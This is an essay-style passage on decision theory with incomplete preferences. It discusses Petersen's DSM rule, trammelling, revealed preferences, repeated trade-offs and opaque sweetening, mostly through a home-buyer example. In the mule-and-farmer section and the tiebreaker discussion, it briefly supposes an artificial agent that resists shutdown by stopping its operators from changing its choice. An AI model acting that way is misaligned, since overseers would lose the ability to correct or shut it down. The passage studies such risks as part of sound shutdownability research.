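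Propositions 8 and 9 establish a minimum number of options that stay free. Petersen also describes his result as an upper bound on trammelling, set by the number of comparability classes, and his 2024 seminar similarly included a bound on how far his rule can make behaviour fit a complete ranking. But the example has three classes, and as many as 16 gaps can be closed at once. If every class has *m* options with no ties, the theorem guarantees that one gap in every *m*² stays open. That is one gap in nine with three options per class, and one in a hundred with ten.

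The guarantee also requires each class to have a best option. If a seller could always find a slightly cheaper cottage, no cottage would be the best, and Proposition 9 would protect none of them.

When preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, Global-DSM can never close a gap between X and Y if exactly the same options are better than each, because any joined tree that excludes one will also exclude the other. But the gap can close if some option Z is better than X and not better than Y. The agent can't find Y at least as good as Z, since by transitivity it would then prefer Y to X. It therefore has no preference between Z and Y and may turn down Z for Y. If it then discovers X, it must refuse X, because it could have had Z, which is better.

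Mandler's test for a tie requires this condition, that the same options be better than both, and also that the same options be worse than both. The gaps that the small-improvement test detects can fail the first requirement. The buyer has a gap between A and B partly because A-plus is better than A but not better than B, so the gap can close if she could ever be offered A-plus. A gap is safe from this only if no such improvement is among the agent's possible options, which is why the theorem protects only the best option in each class.

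### When options do not form classes

Transitive preferences don't guarantee transitive comparability, so Proposition 9 has to assume both. Petersen illustrates the assumption with options described by two values. The agent can compare two options only if they share the first value, and it then prefers the one with the higher second value. If the first value is the number of timesteps an artificial agent runs before shutdown, and the second is the number of coins it collects, then all runs of a given length form one class, and the best option in each class is the run with the most coins.

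Comparability is therefore transitive if the agent ranks all runs of equal length against one another and never ranks runs of different lengths. But the theorem's guarantee still covers only the best run of each length. Suppose the agent turns down a ten-step run with six coins for a twenty-step run with seven, then discovers that it could switch to a ten-step run with five. Global-DSM requires it to refuse, so in this choice it acts as if it preferred the longer run.

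In other cases, comparability is not transitive. In the example from *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David both like sausage pizza best and plain cheese least. As a pair, they can compare pepperoni with sausage and sausage with anchovy, but not pepperoni with anchovy. When preferences are incomplete, a single option that is comparable with everything is enough to make transitivity fail, because transitivity would then make every option comparable with every other.

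The buyer's preferences can fail in the same way. She would choose the cottage at half price over the flat, so the half-price cottage is comparable with both A and B, which are not comparable with each other. Her options form separate classes only if prices stay within a narrow range. Many agents probably rank some outcome, such as losing everything they own, below all others, and one such outcome violates the assumption if their preferences have any gaps.

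Proposition 9 counts classes, so it doesn't apply without them. Proposition 8 doesn't require classes, but it doesn't protect the gaps of pizzas that are worse than sausage. Some of those gaps are safe anyway. A single agent with John and David's joint preferences would never lose its gap between pepperoni and anchovy, because sausage is the only pizza better than either. But it could lose the gap between mushroom and anchovy. If it turned down pepperoni for anchovy and then discovered that it could have mushroom, it would have to refuse mushroom.

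Lotteries over runs of different lengths cause the same difficulty, even if the runs themselves fall neatly into classes. Suppose each lottery has two values, one for how good it is if the agent is shut down early and one for how good it is if the agent is shut down late. The agent prefers one lottery to another if the first is at least as good on both values and better on at least one, which is roughly how Timestep Dominance compares lotteries. The agent then prefers (2,2) to both (1,0) and (0,1) but can't rank those two against each other, so comparability is not transitive.

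The lottery (2,2) doesn't close the gap between (1,0) and (0,1), because under Global-DSM it counts against both. But (2,0) is better than (1,0) and not better than (0,1). If the agent turned down (2,0) for (0,1) and then discovered (1,0), it would have to refuse (1,0). A gap between two options can close whenever the agent could meet a lottery that is better than one of them but not the other.

### Discovery combined with chance

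Propositions 7 to 9 and Corollary 2 exclude chance events. Petersen left trees with both chance events and awareness growth for later work, though he suspected they would not change his main conclusions.

The earlier example, in which a coin toss determines which homes are available, shows one difficulty. Suppose that on heads the buyer can choose between the remote cottage and the suburban flat, and plans to take the flat. On tails, she expects only the central flat to be available. The coin lands tails, and she then discovers that she could have the roadside cottage instead.

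Accepting the roadside cottage would complete the one dominated plan in that example, the suburban flat on heads and the roadside cottage on tails. An extension of Global-DSM that compared whole plans would therefore make her refuse the cottage, but only because she had planned to take the flat on heads. If she had planned to take the remote cottage on heads instead, she could accept the roadside cottage, since no other plan beats taking those two cottages.

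Petersen's results also assume that discoveries do not change the agent's preferences, so it must already have preferences over options it has never thought of. *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) instead models agents that revise both their utilities and their probabilities as they become aware of new outcomes or new states of the world. These agents maximise expected utility, so their preferences are already complete. But the buyer could revise her preferences in a similar way. When she first learns that houseboats exist, she may rethink what she wants from a home and no longer consider the same cottage the best, and Proposition 9 does not cover a class whose best option changes. Petersen notes that nobody has yet given a satisfactory general account of choice under unawareness, even for agents with complete preferences.

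## Is an agent that commits to a plan already acting on complete preferences?

Petersen's theorems concern which outcomes remain open to an agent. If the buyer could end up with either the cottage or the flat when she started, and still can after any number of trades, he says her choices haven't trammelled her. After working through this argument, Wentworth tentatively concluded that it proved something of little use, because an agent that picks a plan and carries it out acts from then on as if its preferences were complete. In his view, it hardly matters that the agent could have picked a different plan.

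### Two definitions of trammelling

In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen defines trammelling as repeated choice shrinking the set of permissible options. By this definition, Thornley's policy trammelled Rosa because she could no longer choose freely between A1 and B1, but DSM doesn't trammel the buyer when she knows the decision tree.

Wentworth asks instead about *revealed preferences*, the preferences an observer would infer from what an agent does, especially from what it will give up resources to bring about. For him, trammelling occurs if these become complete, no matter when. If the buyer settles on the flat at the outset and then turns down every cottage, all the trammelling happened at time zero.

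Wentworth supports this by imagining someone who admits that an agent's preferences would fill in over time, but denies that this is trammelling because nobody could predict which way they would fill in. He thinks this would just redefine the word, and that Petersen does the same when he appeals to the many plans open at the start. The parallel isn't exact, because Petersen's definition counts Rosa and Tom as trammelled even though nobody could have predicted which way their gaps would close. They count because each lost a choice they once had.

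But the definition misses a case that matters to Wentworth. John and David sign their contract before any offers arrive, and then act on a complete ranking. Unless signing counts as one of the repeated choices, nothing drops out of their permissible set afterwards. Petersen's first description of the worry, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, would have covered them. It describes agents whose behaviour converges on that of an agent with complete preferences, which is closer to Wentworth's definition than to Petersen's later one.

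### The mule and the farmer

Petersen and Chen illustrate the terms they take from Bradley with a mule that can't rank hay against water. Going to either is permissible and neither is mandatory, so when the mule sets off towards the water, an onlooker learns only which one it has actually chosen. If the mule could turn round without losing anything, going to the hay would still be permissible under DSM.

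Wentworth replied that he didn't think the difference between what is mandatory and what the agent actually chooses mattered for his purposes. A farmer who needs the hay to last the winter might agree, because if the mule eats it, knowing that the water was also permissible doesn't help the farmer.

The farmer might care more about what the mule does if someone shuts a gate in front of the water. A mule that had merely picked the water could go to the hay instead, while one that now preferred water would push at the gate. Wentworth feared an agent like the second mule, which chooses between being shut down and staying on, and then actively stops its operators from changing the result. DSM doesn't require the mule to push at the gate, because hay is still no worse than water, but that doesn't settle whether DSM prevents it from pushing.

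### The same menu tomorrow

Petersen mainly replies that no complete ranking predicts such an agent's choices from one problem to the next. Suppose the buyer can choose from A, A-plus and B today, and picks B. An observer who concludes that she prefers B to A-plus will predict B whenever she faces the same three homes, but tomorrow she may pick A-plus. If the observer instead concludes that she ranks the two equally, she should always choose a slightly cheaper version of B over A-plus, but she won't always do so.

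This reply needs two separate decision problems. But by Petersen's own account, later decisions that an agent foresees belong to the same tree. If the buyer foresees both days, her outcome is a pair of homes, and some complete ranking puts whichever pair she ends up with on top. Thornley made a similar point about money pumps. An agent that avoids dominated plans always ends up with an option to which it strictly prefers none of the others it could have had. Within any one tree, an observer can therefore treat the agent as ranking all such options equally at the top and everything else below them.

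One commenter agreed that incomplete preferences are useful for predicting what an agent will do, but questioned the hope that they could also help people design agents that behave less dangerously. He argued that if an agent with complete preferences could have made every decision that an agent with incomplete preferences makes, a designer might as well give the agent complete preferences.

That conclusion goes too far. A complete ranking fits each tree, but different trees may need different rankings. In the example of the two holiday homes, a ranking that ranked all three permissible plans equally couldn't also value each purchase separately, so no single complete agent would do everything the buyer might do. The commenter's claim is more defensible for a single run of a single agent, since an observer who sees only that run can always find a complete ranking that explains it.

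People can look like this too. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses incomplete preferences to explain several known oddities of human choice. One is coherent arbitrariness, in which a person puts a more or less arbitrary value on something and then makes choices consistent with it. Someone who saw only the later choices would find an orderly ranking and might not suspect that it began arbitrarily.

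### Input preferences and revealed preferences

Wentworth eventually concluded that much of his disagreement with Petersen arose because they were discussing different kinds of preferences. Petersen starts with *input preferences*, which the agent feeds into a decision rule such as DSM. Wentworth had been thinking about the preferences an observer would infer from the resulting behaviour, which may differ from the input preferences.

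Petersen doubted that observers could infer much about an agent's preferences from its choices. When outcomes are uncertain, a choice depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences, so a single choice gives the observer "one equation in two unknowns". Economists often get round this by assuming, for instance, that the agent's beliefs match the objective chances. Wentworth accepted that behaviour usually leaves preferences underdetermined, but argued that it can sometimes show that preferences have a gap. If an agent pays for improvements on each side of a supposed gap but refuses to pay to move across it in either direction, no complete ranking fits its behaviour, provided that the offers cover enough pairs of options.

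For example, suppose the seller states the odds, the buyer believes him, and she can pay €10 to move ten percentage points of probability from one home to another. An agent that maximises expected value and values every euro equally will pay if it considers the second home worth over €100 more than the first.

| Probability moves | A complete agent pays if | The buyer |
|---|---|---|
| From A-minus to A | Always, since A is worth €500 more | Pays |
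| From A to B | B is worth over €100 more than A | Refuses |
| From B to A | B is worth over €100 less than A | Refuses |
| From A-minus to B | B is worth less than €400 below A | Refuses |

If the buyer were such an agent, her refusals to move probability between A and B would mean that B's value is within €100 of A's. B would then be worth at least €400 more than A-minus, so she would pay to move probability from A-minus to B. She refuses to do so, which means no value for B is consistent with all her choices.

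An observer could hide this gap by choosing a convenient notation. *Constructive Decision Theory* recounts that Savage, troubled by the difficulty of telling indifference from incompleteness, used the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is automatically complete, since at least one of any two options is not preferred to the other. But the gap makes the relation intransitive for the buyer, because A is not preferred to B and B is not preferred to A-minus, yet A is preferred to A-minus.

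Wentworth's distinction also explains why a new decision rule didn't satisfy him. To infer an agent's preferences, an observer has to assume some rule, such as that the agent pays to shift probability between outcomes exactly when it prefers the outcome that becomes more likely. A designer can have the agent use a different rule internally, perhaps DSM or the Caprice Rule. But Wentworth wanted the agent to refuse certain payments, and the designer still has to show that it will, because a rule that accepts incomplete preferences doesn't guarantee those refusals.

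Petersen thought that DSM would pass. He argued that there will always be several options among which DSM doesn't force a choice, and that the agent won't try to move probability towards any one of them. Wentworth remained unsure.

### Choosing either, or refusing to pay

Wentworth normally uses "no preference" to mean that an agent won't trade either option for the other. Petersen's test for a gap is whether the agent may choose either option arbitrarily. An agent can pass Petersen's test and still be willing to trade one option for the other.

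Suppose the buyer can take the flat, or pay a €10 fee and take cottage A. The cottage is no worse than the flat even with the fee, so DSM lets her pay. If the fee were on the flat instead, DSM would let her pay it and take the flat. DSM stops her from paying only when she could have had an outcome she prefers, such as the same cottage without the fee. In either case she has no reason to pay or to refuse, but an observer who sees her pay will infer that she prefers the option she paid for.

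Petersen's argument that the buyer won't shift probability between permissible options rests on an analogy with complete preferences. An expected utility maximiser's permissible options all have the same utility, so every lottery over them has the same expected utility. This can fail when preferences have gaps. Suppose the options are a remote cottage (quiet 3, company 0), a central flat (quiet 0, company 3) and a terraced house (quiet 1, company 1). The buyer can't rank any two of them, so all three are permissible. But a fair coin toss between the cottage and the flat averages 1.5 on both scores, and she would pay something to exchange the house for the toss. If she could have tossed a coin from the beginning, DSM would have ruled out the house and the problem wouldn't arise.

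Thornley relates the two senses by separating the decision rule, which may allow several options, from a *tiebreaker* that picks one of them. The agent might break ties at random, or by keeping what it already has if the rule allows that. An agent that breaks ties the second way often refuses to trade across a gap, as Wentworth expected, even though its decision rule allows the trade.

Thornley also suggests that training an artificial agent to choose arbitrarily between two things may dispose it not to spend anything to get one instead of the other, since these behaviors usually go together in people. That may be true, but DSM doesn't imply it. Petersen agreed that permissibility alone wouldn't make an agent willing to be shut down, and that Thornley's proposal needs further requirements.

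### Crossing a gap on the way to something better

Another commenter proposed a test case, the tree in which the buyer can reach A-plus only by first taking flat B. Under DSM, as under the Caprice Rule, she must give up cottage A for flat B, though she can't rank them, and may then keep the flat or go on to A-plus.

The commenter thought that any agent that foresees the whole tree must either choose A and pass up a certain gain, or choose B and so act to change which side of the gap it is on. The commenter had understood that incomplete preferences were hoped to make an agent improve its position on whichever side it was on, without ever moving itself across the gap or resisting being moved.

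The buyer would even pay to choose the flat on the way to A-plus. If the seller charged €300 for that choice, she would still end up €200 better off with A-plus than with A. DSM would require her to pay, and would then allow her to keep the flat. An observer who saw only the payment would conclude that she values the flat at least €300 more than the cottage. In the mirror-image tree, where she can reach a cheaper flat only through a cottage, she would pay to hold the cottage. No ranking of the homes she holds along the way explains both payments, but an observer who knew about the later trades could explain them by her preference for a lower price.

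Wentworth had wanted a case in which the later trade is possible but not certain. The scores from the unforeseen-offer example provide one: cottage A has 10 for quiet and 0 for company, A-plus has 11 and 1, and the flat has 0 and 10.

| Chance that someone offers A-plus for the flat | Average quiet if she takes the flat and accepts | Average company | Does DSM allow A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 | Yes |
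| 90% | 9.9 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 95% | 10.45 | 1.45 | No |
| 100% | 11 | 1 | No |

With these numbers, DSM forces her to take the flat only if the chance of the offer is at least ten in eleven. If the chance is lower, she may take either the flat or the cottage.

Her tiebreaker decides where she finishes. The next table returns to the certain offer, and supposes that she already holds one of the homes.

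| Tiebreaker | Starts with A, ends with | Starts with B, ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current home if DSM allows it | B | B |
| Finish with the kind of home she started with | A-plus | B |
| Toss a coin | A-plus or B | A-plus or B |

DSM allows all three. A buyer who keeps her current home whenever she can ends up in a flat from either starting point, so someone who saw only this tree would think she preferred flats. The commenter thought the second tiebreaker described such agents best, but found it no more reassuring. An agent that always returns to the side it started on will still take whatever steps it needs to reach the best outcome there, including stopping anyone from moving it.

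By Petersen's definition, none of this is trammelling. Before her first step, the buyer could end up with A-plus or B, and she still can after it. She gave up A because she prefers A-plus, as an agent with complete preferences would. The case separates two things Wentworth had treated together. Her revealed preferences over the homes she finally keeps need not become complete. But she spends resources to get from one side of a gap to the other whenever a good enough trade is available, and Wentworth wanted an agent that never does this.

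The commenter also predicted that an agent that failed to use such routes would notice what it was missing and modify itself. An agent using DSM already uses these routes, so it has no such reason to change.

### What an observer would need to see

Petersen's definition concerns whether making choices removes freedom that the agent's own standards allowed. Wentworth's concerns what the agent will end up spending resources to bring about. Four patterns of behaviour show how the two definitions can give different results. In each, the buyer chooses between A and B many times, and neither choice can lead to a better home.

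| What she does | Has her permissible set shrunk? | Does she reveal a preference between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays free to take either, and never pays to switch | No | No |
| Stays free to take either, but once she has picked B she pays to avoid A | No | Yes |
| Comes to have to refuse A, but won't pay for better odds of B | Yes | Not by what she pays |
| Comes to have to refuse A, and pays for better odds of B | Yes | Yes |

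To find out whether the set has shrunk, an observer would have to run the same agent many times from the same point, with and without a history of earlier choices. If some runs with the history end in A and others in B, both remain permissible. If they all end in B, the set may have shrunk, but a fixed tiebreaker could produce the same result. To tell which, the observer would need to vary what the agent holds at the start or know how it breaks ties.

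Payments are easier to test within a single run. The observer can wait until the buyer is on her way to the flat, propose diverting her to the cottage, and see whether she pays to prevent it. The observer must also propose the reverse to a buyer on her way to the cottage. Neither home must lead to anything better, or the buyer may pay to keep a later trade available and the observer will mistake that payment for a preference between the two homes.

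*Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* identifies a gap differently, by assuming that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either one now. This test should work for someone who expects further thought to settle the matter. It would miss a buyer who has finished thinking and still can't rank the cottage against the flat, since she would gain nothing by waiting.

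All these tests let the observer decide what to offer. The task is harder for an observer who can only use whatever choices happen to come up. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, study that situation and show that checking whether a set of choices is consistent with maximising some preference becomes computationally hard when the preference need not be complete.

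## Do repeated gambles force an agent to fix its trade-offs?

In several earlier examples, the buyer scores homes for quiet and for company but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Choices that are each acceptable alone can then combine into a dominated plan. To avoid this, she has to make her trade-offs consistent.

### Preferences as unanimous agreement

Economists model an agent like this with a set of utility functions, in her case one for quiet and one for company. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that the model fits any agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness, provided the set of possible prizes is compact, which every finite set is. The agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function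 in the set. It strictly prefers the first lottery if that lottery's expected utility is also higher on at least one function.

The idea predates the proof. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they thought this more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop it. The three economists quote this suggestion in a 2002 draft of the paper.

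In 1962, Robert Aumann instead looked for a single utility function that gives a higher value to whichever lottery the agent strictly prefers, and equal values to lotteries it is indifferent between. An agent that maximises such a function always makes a choice its preferences permit. But as Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, a single function does not show where the agent's preferences are incomplete or what else it might have chosen.

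The two approaches are closely related. If the buyer's set contains quiet and company, adding a third function that weights quiet at 30% and company at 70% changes nothing, because it agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other. The same is true of any other weighted sum without negative weights. If both weights are positive, the sum is also one of Aumann's functions. Quiet alone is not, because it scores two equally quiet homes the same even if one is better for company.

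### How a coin can rule out a compromise

The earlier example of the terraced house showed that a coin toss can beat a compromise. Suppose the scores for quiet and company are now (4,0) for the remote cottage, (0,4) for the central flat and (1,1) for the terraced house. A fair coin toss between the cottage and the flat averages (2,2), which beats the house on both counts and so rules it out, although the buyer prefers neither the cottage nor the flat to the house.

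Evren gives a similar example about an academic who must book a restaurant for a guest without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian dishes, and a third serves both but less well. If the third is bad enough, the academic does better by picking one of the first two at random. Evren credits Klaus Nehring with first noticing this effect of incomplete preferences, in 1997. He also describes Yuval Heller's proposal that an agent should choose an option only if there is no mixture of the available options that the agent prefers to it.

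We can also see what is wrong with the terraced house by giving quiet a weight *w* and company a weight 1 − *w*. The cottage then scores 4*w*, the flat 4(1 − *w*) and the house 1. Whatever *w* is, either the cottage or the flat scores at least 2, so the house never comes first.

These two faults always go together. The economics paper *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) uses the Wald–Pearce lemma, which concerns someone who doesn't know the true state of the world. By this lemma, an action is not best under any belief if and only if some random mixture of actions does better in every state. For the buyer, the two scores replace the states and the weights replace the beliefs.

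Repetition has almost the same effect as the coin. Suppose the buyer rents one of these three homes each year, and each year's scores add to her total. Two years in the terraced house give her (2,2), while a year in the cottage and a year in the flat give her (4,4). So she should choose the house at most once, however many years she rents.

This reasoning assumes that a gamble can be better than an option even if none of the gamble's possible outcomes is better than that option. Some decision theorists reject this assumption. For example, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) contrasts the use of several utility functions with a rival theory of choice between lotteries.

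### Why every undominated plan has weights

The terraced house illustrates a general result. Suppose an agent has finitely many utility functions, faces a finite decision tree and can randomise among its plans. Then every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of those functions with positive weights.

The reason is geometric. Each plan the buyer can follow without randomising has an average score for quiet and an average score for company, so we can plot it as a point on a graph. A finite tree has finitely many such plans. By randomising among them, she can also reach every point on the lines between these points and in the area they enclose, so the results open to her form a polygon.

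An undominated plan must lie on the upper-right boundary of this polygon, where she can gain on one score only by losing on the other. Suppose it lies on an edge where gaining one point of quiet means losing two points of company. If quiet has a weight of 2/3 and company a weight of 1/3, every point on that edge gets the same weighted score, and every other point in the polygon gets a lower one because the polygon is convex. If the plan is at a corner, many weights give it the highest score. With three or more utility functions, the polygon becomes a solid with flat faces, but the argument is similar.

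The converse is easier to prove. If a plan maximises a weighted sum with positive weights, no other plan can dominate it, because a dominating plan would have a higher sum. This fails if a weight can be zero. For example, if company has zero weight, (4,0) ties with (4,1), which dominates it.

The result also depends on the boundary having straight edges. Suppose the buyer could choose any point on a quarter circle running from (1,0) to (0,1). The point (1,0) is undominated, because every other point has less quiet. But if she gives company any weight, she can do better by moving slightly along the curve, since at first she gains much more company than she loses in quiet.

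*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) discusses such cases when the scores belong to different people. It cites a 1953 theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell that every undominated point is at least the limit of points that maximise sums with positive weights. The point (1,0) is such a limit, as the weight on company shrinks towards zero. But with three or more people, some of these limits can be dominated.

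A finite tree avoids both problems. *"Near" Weighted Utilitarian Characterizations of Pareto Optima*, another version of the paper, proves that if the possible results form a shape with flat faces, the undominated points are exactly those that maximise a sum with positive weights. It notes that this also follows from the 1953 theorem. Such a shape has finitely many faces, and each face includes its own edges, so taking limits adds no new points.

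Some agents need infinitely many utility functions to represent their preferences. Evren notes that, by a result of Aumann's, if the lotteries available to such an agent form a shape with flat faces, every undominated lottery maximises some single utility function that respects all the agent's strict preferences.

Two well-known theorems also lead to weighted sums. One is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955, which assumes that a society and each of its members maximise expected utility. If the society finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant, with no negative weights. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) extends this result.

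If we treat quiet and company as the members of a society, any completion of the buyer's preferences that follows expected utility theory must rank options by a weighted sum of the two scores. Neither weight can be zero, since she strictly prefers an improvement in either score when the other is unchanged. The geometric result shows that if she follows an undominated plan, her choices in that tree are the same as those she would make under some completion, even if she never completes her preferences.

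The other is Wald's complete class theorem, from statistics. A statistician chooses a rule for estimating something unknown, and how well each rule does depends on the unknown's true value. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) gives a version in which only Bayesian rules can be optimal, under conditions that include a convex measure of loss. A Bayesian rule minimises the average loss given some prior probabilities, which play the same role as the buyer's weights.

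### Why the weights must agree across decisions

When a plan covers several decisions, the same weights have to justify all of them. Suppose the buyer is renting for two years. This year she can have a cottage that scores (4,0) or a flat that scores (0,4). Next year she can have the same cottage or a less central flat that scores (0,2). A plan's score is the sum of its scores for the two years, and her choice this year doesn't affect next year's offers.

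| This year | Next year | Total quiet | Total company | Weight on quiet that makes the plan best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | Cottage | 8 | 0 | 1/2 or more |
| Cottage | Flat | 4 | 2 | None |
| Flat | Cottage | 4 | 4 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Flat | Flat | 0 | 6 | 1/3 or less |

The buyer can't rank the two homes in either year alone. But renting the cottage and then the flat gives her a total of (4,2), while the opposite order gives (4,4). If she rents the cottage this year and refuses dominated totals, she must rent it again next year. If she rents the flat this year, she can still choose either home next year.

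No pair of weights fits both choices. By choosing the cottage this year, she gives up four points of company for four of quiet, which makes sense only if a point of quiet is worth at least as much as a point of company. By choosing the flat next year, she gives up four points of quiet for two of company, which makes sense only if a point of company is worth at least two of quiet. Over the two years, she ends up with two fewer points of company and the same amount of quiet as if she had made the opposite choice each year.

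Tossing a fair coin each year doesn't help. Her average total would be (4,3), which is still worse than (4,4). She can leave at most one of the two years to chance, because the two homes tie at a weight of 1/2 this year and 1/3 next year.

The same reasoning applies to any number of decisions if their scores are added together and no choice changes the options in another decision. The weighted score of the total is then the sum of the choices' weighted scores. To maximise it, the buyer must use the same weights in every decision and choose the option with the highest weighted score. By the geometric result, any undominated combination of choices must therefore fit a single set of weights.

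Chance events can link decisions even if the buyer makes only one of them, because her average scores combine the outcomes of every branch. In the earlier coin-toss example, she could plan to take a suburban flat (0,1) over a remote cottage (3,0) on heads, and a roadside cottage (1,0) over a central flat (0,3) on tails. The first choice requires a weight on quiet of at most 1/4 and the second requires at least 3/4. No weight fits both, so DSM rejects the combination.

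### When the weights can differ

The buyer's preferences don't determine which weights she must use. In the two-year example, she can choose a total of (8,0), (4,4) or (0,6). Even after she picks one, an observer can only narrow her weights to a range. Danan and colleagues find that the weights are not unique in Harsanyi's theorem either, and that the problem is worse when the members' preferences are incomplete. In their version, the society can also keep its preferences incomplete by using a set of weights.

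She also need not use the same weights each year if the scores don't simply add up across years. Suppose a year in the country makes her enjoy the city more, so the flat is worth five points of company next year if she rents the cottage first. That plan now gives her (4,5), which is undominated even if she can randomise. Her overall plan still maximises a weighted sum of the two total scores, but an observer who judged each year by the flat's usual scores would conclude that she had changed her weights.

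Her beliefs matter too. Danan and colleagues report that Harsanyi's result generally fails when people have different beliefs about uncertain events. Something similar could happen within a single agent that uses different probabilities for different utility functions. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of heads at 80% when she averages quiet but at 50% when she averages company. If she gives the two averages equal weight, a point of quiet counts 1.6 times as much as a point of company on heads, and 0.4 times as much on tails. Her exchange rate therefore differs between the two branches even though she uses one set of weights for the whole plan.

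Finally, she may use new weights for a decision that she did not consider part of the same problem. Suppose she rents the cottage this year without thinking about next year, and then discovers next year's offers. Under Global-DSM, she compares her two possible totals, (8,0) and (4,2), with (0,4), the score of this year's flat alone, because the rule leaves out whatever might have followed the flat she turned down. None of these dominates another, so she may rent the flat next year. If she does, she ends up with less company than she could have had, but only because she did not look far enough ahead.

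### Many decisions over a long life

The more decisions an agent plans together, the more precisely its choices fix its exchange rate. Suppose the buyer knows she will receive ten offers. Each lets her take either one point of quiet or some amount of company. The amount of company differs between offers, from 0.2 points to 2 points in steps of 0.2. She can't rank the two sides of any offer, and her scores add up across offers.

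She can respond to these offers in 1,024 ways, but only 11 are undominated. In each of these, she takes quiet whenever the amount of company on offer is below some cutoff, and company whenever it is above. Under any other plan, she turns down company for quiet in one offer and accepts a smaller amount of company in another. By reversing those two choices, she could get the same amount of quiet and more company.

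Her first few choices can therefore settle most of the rest. Suppose she chooses quiet over 1 point of company, and later chooses 1.4 points of company over quiet. She must then choose quiet in the four offers with less than 1 point of company, and company in the three offers with more than 1.4. She can still choose either option in the one remaining offer, which has 1.2 points.

Using a different exchange rate each time can leave her with less company for the same amount of quiet. If she tosses a fair coin for every offer, she gets on average 5 points of quiet and 5.5 of company. If she instead takes quiet in the five offers with the least company and company in the other five, she gets 5 points of quiet and 8 of company.

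Yet she still has 11 undominated plans to choose from, ranging from 10 points of quiet and no company to 11 points of company and no quiet. With a hundred offers over the same range, she would have 101, although they would make up a far smaller share of all possible plans. Petersen would not call this trammelling, because the agent never loses a plan that was permissible at the start. But an observer who watched her respond to a hundred offers could work out her exchange rate quite precisely, which is what concerned Wentworth.

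Her gaps may also be narrower to begin with. Suppose, like Thornley's agent choosing between careers, she considers only two exchange rates reasonable, one with weights of 0.4 on quiet and 0.6 on company, and the other with these reversed. Under both rates, quiet is better in the three offers with the least company, and company is better in the three with the most. That leaves four offers with gaps and only five undominated plans. Repeated decisions can force her to settle on an exchange rate, but only within the range her preferences already left open.

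Her exchange rate also applies to gambles. If one of the ten offers were a 50% chance of two points of quiet instead of one point for certain, her average scores would be the same, and her plan would require the same choice. Within the plan, she will therefore give up company for a better chance of quiet if the rate is good enough. Under Thornley's policy, Rosa had no such reason to give anything up for better odds.

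The buyer would have much more freedom if she foresaw none of the ten offers. Global-DSM would then let her take either side of every offer. Whether she chooses quiet or company, her final total has more of it than the result recorded for the option she turned down, so no rejected option can dominate what she ends up with. She could use a different exchange rate each time, and might end up with much less company than a plan made in advance would have given her.

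Most agents have some idea of what they will be offered but no exact list. If the buyer assigns a probability to each of the ten offers, all ten belong to one decision tree, even if she never receives some of them. To follow an undominated plan for that tree, she must choose a single exchange rate before the first offer arrives. She can avoid choosing one by planning for each offer only when it comes, but she may then end up with a worse total.

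## Do sound rules for choosing between lotteries require complete preferences?

The buyer has to fix an exchange rate only when she plans several decisions together. But chance can create problems for an agent with preference gaps even in a single choice. Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) presents a puzzle based on the kind of gap that the small-improvement test detects. The puzzle is now called *opaque sweetening*, and Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* retells it with vouchers for a ski holiday and a beach holiday.

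### Two boxes and a coin

In a version with homes, the seller tosses a fair coin and hides the result. If it lands heads, he puts the contract for cottage A in a plain box and the contract for flat B in a bonus box. If it lands tails, he does the reverse. He then adds €500 to the bonus box, turning A into A-plus or B into B-plus. The buyer can take either box but can't look inside first.

| | Heads | Tails |
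|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A | B |
| Bonus box | B-plus | A-plus |

She might reason state by state. She has no preference between A and B-plus if the coin landed heads, and none between B and A-plus if it landed tails. Either way, she doesn't prefer what is in the bonus box to what is in the plain box, so she may take either box.

Or she might compare the boxes as lotteries. The plain box gives her an even chance of A or B, and the bonus box an even chance of A-plus or B-plus. The chances are the same and the homes in the bonus box are cheaper, so she must take the bonus box. The rule she used earlier, which compares average scores for quiet and company, gives the same answer. If A scores (10,0), B scores (0,10) and €500 adds a point to each score, the plain box averages (5,5) and the bonus box (6,6).

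Doody presents the conflict as four principles that an agent with gaps can't satisfy together:

- *Neutrality*: be indifferent between gambles that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- *Strict Dominance*: prefer a gamble that does better in every state.
- *Sensitivity to Sweetening*: if two options tie, anything you prefer to one you should also prefer to the other.
- *Never Worse*: you need not prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which you prefer its outcome.

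The conflict appears with a third box that holds B on heads and A on tails, with no bonus. By Neutrality, the buyer is indifferent between the third box and the plain one. By Strict Dominance, she prefers the bonus box to the third box. By Sensitivity to Sweetening, she must then prefer the bonus box to the plain one, but under Never Worse she need not.

Doody doubts that this result should be very troubling, because the best reason to accept either Neutrality or Never Worse is also a reason to reject the other. Supporters of Neutrality think that only outcomes and their probabilities matter. Supporters of Never Worse, among whom Doody counts Miriam Schoenfield, think it also matters which outcomes occur together, since the buyer can learn from this how her options compare. Hare cautiously sides with comparing lotteries. According to Doody, Hare thinks that any reason the buyer can give for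 choosing the plain box applies equally to the bonus box, which also has the money.

### The case for comparing lotteries

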